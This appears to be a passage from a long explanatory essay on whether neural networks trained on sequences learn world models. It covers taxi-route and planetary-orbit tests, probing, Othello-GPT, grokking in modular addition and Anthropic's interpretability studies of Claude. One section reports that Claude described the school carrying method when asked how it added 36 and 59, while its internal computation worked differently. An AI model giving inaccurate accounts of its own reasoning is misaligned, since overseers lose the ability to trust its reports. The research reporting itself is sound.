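Better tests compare pairs of histories that end on the same cell or on different cells. LR and LLRR both end on cell 3, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A learner that tracks position treats them alike, but the local rule allows R after LR and forbids it after LLRR. RR and LLRR end on different cells, so at least one continuation, in this case R, must be legal after only one of them. The local rule fails to distinguish them because it forbids R after both.

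If C(h) is the set of all legal continuations of a history h, the two requirements are:

same state: C(h₁) = C(h₂)

different states: C(h₁) ≠ C(h₂)

The two requirements come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. The continuations sometimes have to be longer than one move. For instance, cells 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but the robot can go left twice only from cell 3. Both requirements are needed, because a learner that considers every continuation legal meets the first requirement perfectly.

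Ordinary text comes from people writing about the world, and nobody can express that process as a formula. Researchers have therefore mostly measured depth in small worlds whose rules they know.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these requirements into two scores. Compression measures whether a model treats histories that reach the same state alike, and distinction measures whether it tells different states apart. They applied both scores to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. The transformers learned to predict the next direction and never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

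Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next move is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Classifier can read the current intersection from the network's internal activity | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: share of real differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Distinction: share of supposed differences that are real | 0.35 | 0.99 |
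| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides when random legal moves replace 10% of the network's choices | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides when they replace 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes navigated well by ordinary standards, giving the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But a few detours were enough to make it propose streets that don't exist.

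Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether the network could have an accurate map and just make occasional slips, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips did not explain the distortions.

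The scores can confuse unlikely moves with illegal ones, because a network counts as accepting a continuation only if it gives each move a probability above 1%. A network trained on shortest routes may well give a legal but wasteful turn less than 1%, which could lower its distinction score even if it has learned the streets correctly. This doesn't explain the failures after detours, though, where the network had to find a legal way to continue and often didn't.

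*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) raises a more specific objection to the compression score. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, a taxi network's compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Yet in 99.8% of cases, they could read the correct shared intersection from its internal activity after either route. The network had represented the intersection correctly and lost track of its position later, on difficult rides. So a low compression score shows that a network can't reliably keep track of its position, which a driver needs to do on a detour, but it doesn't prove that the network represents one intersection as two.

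The results also depend on the network's training and design. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when the network learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses 48-layer networks because extra layers help transformers track a changing state. The smaller of the original designs had 12 layers. The original scores therefore aren't a limit on what sequence prediction can achieve.

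Vafa and colleagues tried the same approach on general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. If two sets of clues leave the same seating arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score was only 0.21. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40, although their own results give one version of Qwen 0.53. All these models are now several generations old, but their results show how much the two kinds of score can differ.

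### Planetary orbits

Someone who has understood a subject usually learns related things faster. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test for depth in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, they trained a network on one task, gave it a few examples of a new task that depended on the same underlying state, and looked at how it generalized. If the network had learned the state, it should generalize in ways consistent with that state.

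One of their worlds was a row of five cells much like the robot's, with an extra move for staying put. A transformer trained on it predicted a legal move every time. The researchers then gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled histories, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label to histories that end on the same cell and 0.68 for telling different cells apart. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer was more likely to confuse cells that allow the same next moves, like cells 2 and 3, than cells that don't, so it had apparently learned to sort histories partly by which moves could come next.

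Their best-known test used planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which predicts very well where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not describe.

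Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. It did badly even in our own solar system, where it had received the correct force for 1% of the points. They also tested it on five samples of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different, absurd formula for each sample. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was feasible.

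The network had learned to predict orbits without learning anything it could reuse as a law of force. But in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Before training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, and even after training the network represented space poorly. A network that can't work out distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

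Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. A network that could use the last 100 positions then learned something like Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers could read the ellipses' dimensions almost perfectly from its internal activity. When the network could use only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly instead.

This explains well why the original network failed, but it isn't evidence that a transformer would find Newton's law unaided. Newton's law requires only two positions, so the restriction gave the network a large hint. In the simplified data, the sun's pull was also the same in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues checked whether they could read the force from the network, but didn't test whether the network could use it in a new task.

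The most interesting result is that the network with the longer memory predicted orbits better. Prediction error did not favor Newton's laws over Kepler's. An ellipse is also real structure, and much deeper than a list of positions, so a learner can extract a lot of structure without learning the process that generated the data.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a "foundation model", which normally means a large model with many uses. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and fail to see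 that it applied.

### Reading and altering internal states

Several of these studies used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For the robot, a researcher would record the network's activity after many histories, train a probe to predict the current cell from that activity, and test the probe on new histories.

A successful probe is easy to over-interpret, because the probe may be computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. If we write each R as +1 and each L as −1, the robot's position is 3 plus the sum of the moves. Even a very simple probe could learn to add them up from the raw list, without the network. One precaution is to try the same probe on an untrained network. In the taxi study, a probe on an untrained transformer found the right intersection only 10% of the time, so training had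 clearly made a difference.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another precaution in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe reads from a language model whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label as well, which was the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. Since the labels were random, the probe could get them right only by memorizing which word had which label. They defined

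selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 93% on random labels is mostly good at memorizing. If it scores only 70% on the random labels, the network's activity probably makes the real information easy to read.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it. A network could represent the robot's cell perfectly and still choose moves by the local rule, and the probe would give the same result as if the network used the cell to choose. This resembles the person in the first section whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it.

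To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can alter the activity that represents it. After LLRR, they could replace the activity that represents cell 3 with the activity that represents cell 5, leaving the text of the history unchanged. If the network uses its representation of position, it should stop treating R as legal. If it relies on the last two moves, its answer shouldn't change. Altering the activity by the same amount in a random direction provides a control. This test gives stronger evidence than a probe, which shows only that the information can be decoded from the network's activity. Researchers have done this kind of test on networks trained on the board game Othello.

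Such experiments can still mislead. Altering the representation may put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, and its output may then change for reasons unrelated to position. A successful alteration also shows only that the network uses the representation in the cases tested, and the taxi networks show how much can go wrong in other cases.

### Consistency across related questions

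Nobody has a complete account of everything a language model might be asked about, but its answers to related questions should at least agree. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proposes a definition of understanding based on this consistency. It uses an idea from probability theory called a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit whatever happens.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that one river is longer than another and a 50% chance that it isn't. A trader could sell the model two tickets at those prices, each of which pays €1 if its claim is true. The trader collects €1.20 and pays out exactly €1, whichever river is longer. The profit per ticket is

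|p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2 = €0.10

On Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a set of claims to degree (k, ε) if no set of bets against it on up to k related claims guarantees a profit greater than ε. The bets can also involve one claim asked in different ways, so a model that assigns a claim 80% probability in one language and 50% in another can lose money on the difference.

He also proves that perfect text prediction can cause this kind of inconsistency. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. The believers write formally 80% of the time and the deniers 20% of the time. A perfect predictor should then assign the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in an informal one. These probabilities correctly predict what someone would write, but the style of a user's question isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. More text of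 the same kind wouldn't help, because the predictor is already perfect.

Dragonevskiy tested four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. He had decided beforehand that the project would be pointless if the typical guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, and the profit fell below that for all four. He then found larger inconsistencies between questions asked in Russian and in English, and for particular subjects. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its typical loss was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. He found these patterns only after the planned test had failed, so they need confirmation. Nobody has peer-reviewed the paper.

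Consistency is also a weak sign of understanding on its own. A model that gives every claim a probability of 50% is perfectly consistent, and so is someone who believes the Earth is flat and has worked out what that implies. Dragonevskiy found that the largest model was often consistent because it gave nearly everything a probability close to 0 or 1. He accepts that consistency isn't sufficient for knowledge and that his definition leaves out grounding. Consistency tests are more useful for finding subjects where a model's answers depend on the wording of the question.

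Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz instead describe depth by what is inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it uses one internal feature to represent different appearances of the same thing, such as a name and a description. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it has found a computation that connects those facts, so that it no longer relies on storing them separately.

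A network that tracks the robot's cell has reached at least the middle grade. A learner of the addition table would reach the highest grade when it began to calculate answers instead of recalling them. These grades help researchers know what to look for, but one model can be at different grades for different subjects, or use a principled method alongside a shallow one.

### Using the same standards for everyone

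People would fail some of these tests too. San Diego is east of Reno, but in a 1978 experiment by Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, people tended to judge that it was west, presumably because California is mostly west of Nevada. We'd say that their mental map was distorted, not that they had no idea of American geography. Most people can also catch a ball without being able to state a law of force. The orbit test is a fair test of whether a learner has got as far as Newton, but nearly everyone would fail it if it were used to test whether they understand moving objects at all.

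In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, argues that many sceptics about AI don't hold themselves to such standards. He compares the dispute to the way scientists used to dismiss evidence of animal intelligence. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. When their turn came, they rolled the closest ball instead of the one it had moved, so they weren't just copying.

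Gilestro asks sceptics what evidence would change their minds. He says they should state a testable criterion before the results come in, and that meeting it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. If no result could satisfy them, he argues, they have made a stipulation that only looks like an empirical claim. His examples include the stochastic parrot argument.

This charge is fair against some uses of the phrase, but not against the original argument as a whole. Bender and Koller made predictions that could fail, and their prediction about "three plus five equals" did. Their claim that meaning requires communicative intent is about what the word "meaning" means, so no benchmark could refute it, but that doesn't make it empty. We can assess it by asking whether it fits how we use the word and whether it has absurd consequences.

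Gilestro also treats it as a warning sign when someone objects to how a system works instead of what it does. He allows that such an objection can be sound in a particular case. Block's machine is one, because its replies are perfect but it contains only stored conversations. A sceptic who says that a model lacks depth can therefore meet all three of Gilestro's conditions, for example by predicting that the model will treat two routes to the same place differently, or that altering its representation of position won't change its next move.

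A sceptic who predicts that models will fail a test can't reasonably say, after they pass, that the test never mattered. People who credit models with understanding make the same mistake if they blame every failure on the prompt or on the model being out of date.

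## What has been found inside trained networks

If a network predicts moves in a game only from which moves usually follow which, altering its internal record of the position should not change its predictions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a square can therefore depend on much of the game so far.

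The researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as D6 and C4. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data didn't include the rules, the colours or the fact that the squares form a grid. One version learned from a collection of about 140,000 tournament games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

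On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data.

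They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe only adds up the network's activity with fixed weights, so it can do little computation of its own. Its poor score left some doubt about whether the two-layer probe was reading the board from the network or working it out itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of that doubt. It found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a disc that stays black switches labels every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours"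 and "empty", a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. On an untrained network it reached 37%, and always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gave 62%.

To test whether the network used this record, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, without changing the list of moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

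The impossible boards are the best evidence here because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so no training game shows what usually comes next. Bender's explanation, that a model reproduces the distribution of forms and its testers read the rest into the output, doesn't account for this result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also treats the experiment as confirmation that the board representation helps cause the predictions.

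The result also doesn't depend on one network design. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board and represented it similarly. The result may depend on the training games, since the version trained on tournament games made illegal predictions 5% of the time. Perhaps random moves reveal the rules better than purposeful ones, as random walks did for the taxi networks. But the tournament collection was also less than a hundredth the size of the random one, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

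### A board built from local rules

A person reconstructing the board would replay the game, updating the discs after each move. Nanda and his colleagues point out that this would take a network about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't work this way.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a researcher posting as jylin04 and several colleagues found that the network tracks the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who moved. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so the network needs other neurons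 for that.

Many neurons in later layers respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and the team found neurons in just three layers that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Their best guess is that the network uses a collection of rules, but they don't rule out that it also learned a single compact method.

The network sometimes computes legal moves without relying on the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so simpler clues may be enough. But altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that both methods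 operate at once.

In terms of the example of the robot on five cells, Othello-GPT falls between a collection of partial rules and the generating process. Unlike a local rule about the last two moves, it represents the state that the game's rules apply to. But it computes that state with a patchwork of rules, and about one in 10,000 of its predictions is illegal, while a short program that followed the rules of Othello would make no illegal predictions.

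### A network that writes programs

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) reports a related experiment with code. It used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and puts down or picks up markers. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of starting and resulting grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turned each starting grid into its result. The texts never showed where the robot was between instructions.

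A transformer learned to predict these texts one token at a time. Halfway through training, it still repeated itself a lot, and about 10% of its programs were correct. Over the next quarter of training, its programs became much more varied, but the share that were correct rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, it rose to 92%. The network had apparently learned what programs look like well before it learned to write correct ones.

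Jin and Rinard trained probes to read which way the robot was facing, where it was relative to its starting point and whether an obstacle was ahead. On a combined score, the simplest probe reached 63% and the most powerful 82%. During the second half of training, the scores rose along with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

The probes might have learned to run the programs themselves from a list of instructions stored in the network. To check, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move forward", for example. They then trained new probes to read the robot's state under these meanings from the same network activity. If the network stored only the instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the originals. Instead, the most powerful probe's score fell from 82% to 76%, and a medium-sized one's fell from 79% to 67%. So the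 probes did much of the interpreting themselves, but the robot's state was easier to read from the network's activity under the original meanings.

This evidence is weaker than the Othello experiment's because Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to learn, but didn't alter the network's record of the robot to see whether the network would write a different next instruction.

The experiment counters Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Nobody equipped this transformer to interpret the grids, which were just more tokens in the text. The experiment did not test Bender and Koller's original example, a model trained on code without any inputs and outputs. The Karel programs were also very simple, with no loops or conditions.

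### Adding numbers by rotation

Researchers know more about how a network adds modulo 113, the task used earlier to compare the length of a rule with the length of a table of answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and worked out the method it had learned.

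Imagine a clock face with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. To add 20 to 100, you start at 100 and move the hand forward by 20 hours. It passes 0 and stops at 7, which is the right answer. The network does this with points on a circle, in four steps:

1. It converts each number a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how many times the hand goes round as a goes from 0 to 113.
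2. It combines the coordinates of a and b to get those of their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It does all this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

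It never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. It uses several values of k because on any single clock, some wrong answers land next to the correct one. The table compares three possible answers to 100 + 20, assuming all five clocks count equally.

| k | Answer 7 | Answer 15 | Answer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
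| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The numbers 7 and 15 are in almost the same place on the clock with k = 14, but on opposite sides of the clock with k = 35. No wrong answer has a higher total than 23 does.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss considerably. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. They could also reproduce 95% of the variation in the output with five cosine terms, which makes this an unusually complete explanation of a neural network.

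Later work shows that the method is common but not inevitable. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the method in a recurrent network, an older type that includes LSTMs, and altered the parameters to confirm that accuracy depended on these frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random numbers a network starts with determine which frequency each neuron uses after training. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce qualitatively different methods.

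### From memorized answers to a rule

The network didn't use this method at first. It soon answered every training question correctly, but it began to get questions it hadn't been trained on right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual, even though the jump looks sudden.

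They tracked it with two measurements. The loss when they kept only the five frequencies shows how well the rule works by itself, and the loss on the training questions when they removed those frequencies shows how well the network performs without the rule.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation method and relied on it more and more, though its answers to new questions were still poor. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized answers faded and performance on new questions rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which hampered the rotation method until they faded.

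Weight decay caused the network to switch from memorization to the rotation method. This common training technique keeps shrinking a network's parameters unless they help to reduce the loss, and the rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorization does. The loss can't explain the switch, since the memorized answers were already correct. In the team's experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar technique never switched.

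Weight decay helps to fill the gap in the argument from compression, because it adds a penalty for something like the length of the model's description, which the training loss leaves out. The experiment supports the idea that networks can extract a rule from examples, but in this case the examples weren't enough without a bias towards simpler solutions.

This network reached the deepest level by any of the earlier standards, because it calculates its answers with a method that works for the whole table. But it deals with only 113 symbols and one operation, and nothing in its training connects those symbols to quantities of anything.

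### How far the small cases carry over

These experiments refute the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics, but they don't show how often training produces anything more in a chatbot. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms on much harder tasks.

Language models may also give different results from these small networks. The adding network went through its data thousands of times before it generalized, whereas a language model is trained on much of its text only once or a few times. But networks trained on more of the table generalized without the delay, and their performance on new questions improved along with their performance on the training questions. Othello-GPT had about 25 million parameters for a single board game, which left plenty of room for hundreds of separate rules.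 A model that has to cover most of what people write about has less room per subject, which might lead it to use more general methods, or only rough ones.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model with 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

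The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a memorized association of "Austin" with "Dallas" and "capital", but also a path through features for Texas. When they replaced those features with ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude was therefore combining two facts through an intermediate step, Texas, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

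In another experiment, on rhyme, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line's earlier words as well as its ending. In 25 other poems, the team activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the time the line ended in the word they had chosen. So a model that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead. However, the team found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

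Claude also used many of the same features in different languages. When it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the process were active in all three. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Claude give a synonym in whichever language it was using.

In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, these are good examples of connecting facts and of conceptual understanding, where one feature represents different appearances of the same thing. They are also selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The results show that these mechanisms exist in Claude, but they don't show how much of its behaviour works this way.

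### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude adds two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and that training separately produced its method of adding. The explanation fits the parrot objection much better than the answer does, because it repeats what people say about addition without describing what happened. People also give confident but wrong accounts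 of their own thinking, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson documented in 1977, so a false explanation doesn't show that Claude produced the answer without calculating it.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 turned up in unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. Claude was using addition in a text that didn't contain a written sum, which is hard to explain as recall of a familiar phrase.

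In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several other language models do arithmetic. They found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Together, many such neurons explained most of the models' accuracy. The team concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

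The two studies differ more over how impressive the facts are than over the facts themselves. Claude's method also combines partial rules, and such a combination can be exact. If the estimate is off by no more than four, only one number in that range has the right last digit, so the answer is always correct. But the method doesn't extend well to long numbers. To add two 20-digit numbers this way, the model would need an estimate accurate to about 20 digits, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length. On this task, the models had learned more than local regularities, but not a general rule like the one the small network learned for its own kind of addition.

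*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, claims that neural networks generalize by combining simple learned rules in ways that never occurred in training. If so, "it's only heuristics" is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The important questions are how widely the rules apply and whether they fit together, and the answers can vary by subject.

### Correct output from disordered parts

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can produce good output even when its internal workings are disorganized. They compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred some of these networks by repeatedly choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained others to draw the same pictures by the usual method of reducing error in small steps.

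The networks produced the same pictures but were very different inside. Changing one parameter in the bred network for the skull could open or close the mouth, while such changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled" because it represents one thing in several unconnected pieces and mixes up things that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to generalize and learn new things.

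The experiment shows that a network can produce perfect output without being well organized internally, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that has to reproduce one skull gains nothing from learning that jaws move. A language model is trained on text that mentions the same things in many contexts, so it can be more efficient to represent each of them once. Large models seem to contain both fractured and shared representations. Othello-GPT's separate rules for identical patterns in different parts of the board look fractured, while Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 is used in both sums and journal references.

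### Which parts of a model reason

Anthropic researchers reported a more general division in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change in activity at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out some rescaling, they could then score every word in the vocabulary:

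word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at that layer, J is its average effect on the final layer, and W converts final-layer activity into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those the activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five. As it did, the words "halfway" and "done" scored highly inside the model, although neither appeared in the prompt or the answer. The researchers found that only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and they call this part of the model's activity the J-space.

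According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

If this holds up, it partly supports both sides of the parrot dispute. Mitchell is right that fluency is poor evidence of intelligence, since Claude can produce fluent text without the activity that its harder reasoning depends on. But Claude also has representations it can use flexibly for different tasks, which the 2021 description of "haphazardly stitching together" word forms leaves out.

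The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless the researchers extend it, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes information available for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues say that a transformer lacks some of the brain mechanisms in that theory, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

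Anthropic was also studying its own models. It invited outside experts to respond and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts include Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't a replication. Readings from open models are available on the public website Neuronpedia, so other researchers can look for the same division in models that Anthropic didn't build.

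## How models perform on problems unlike their training text

The network that learned to add modulo 113 could answer every question in its table, while Claude's way of adding two-digit numbers doesn't extend to long ones. Researchers have traced the mechanism for only a few tasks like these. For everything else, they have to judge models by their answers to problems that differ from the training text. If models only recombine what they have seen, they should do worse as the problems become less familiar.

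### New combinations of known skills

Researchers can create unfamiliar problems by combining familiar things at random. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing. They asked chatbots to write a few sentences about a random topic, using several random skills. One task combined duelling with metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 answered in the voice of a duellist who boasted that victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

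In the hardest version, the researchers dropped 17 common skills. The remaining 84 allow about 31 million sets of five, or three billion once each set is paired with every topic. The researchers estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in 0.22%. They put the size of RedPajama, a public collection of training text, at no more than 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of times the collection contains a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

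0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of the combinations appear in the training text. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of all the combinations, so at least two fifths of its successes were on combinations that do not appear there.

| Skills combined | Expected occurrences of each combination, at most | GPT-4's full marks | Successes that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | can't tell |
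| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | at least 40% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | nearly all |

The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, though people checked samples of the grading. If five-skill combinations were twice as common as estimated, the five-skill result would no longer hold, but the six-skill result would still hold if the estimate were more than fifty times too low.

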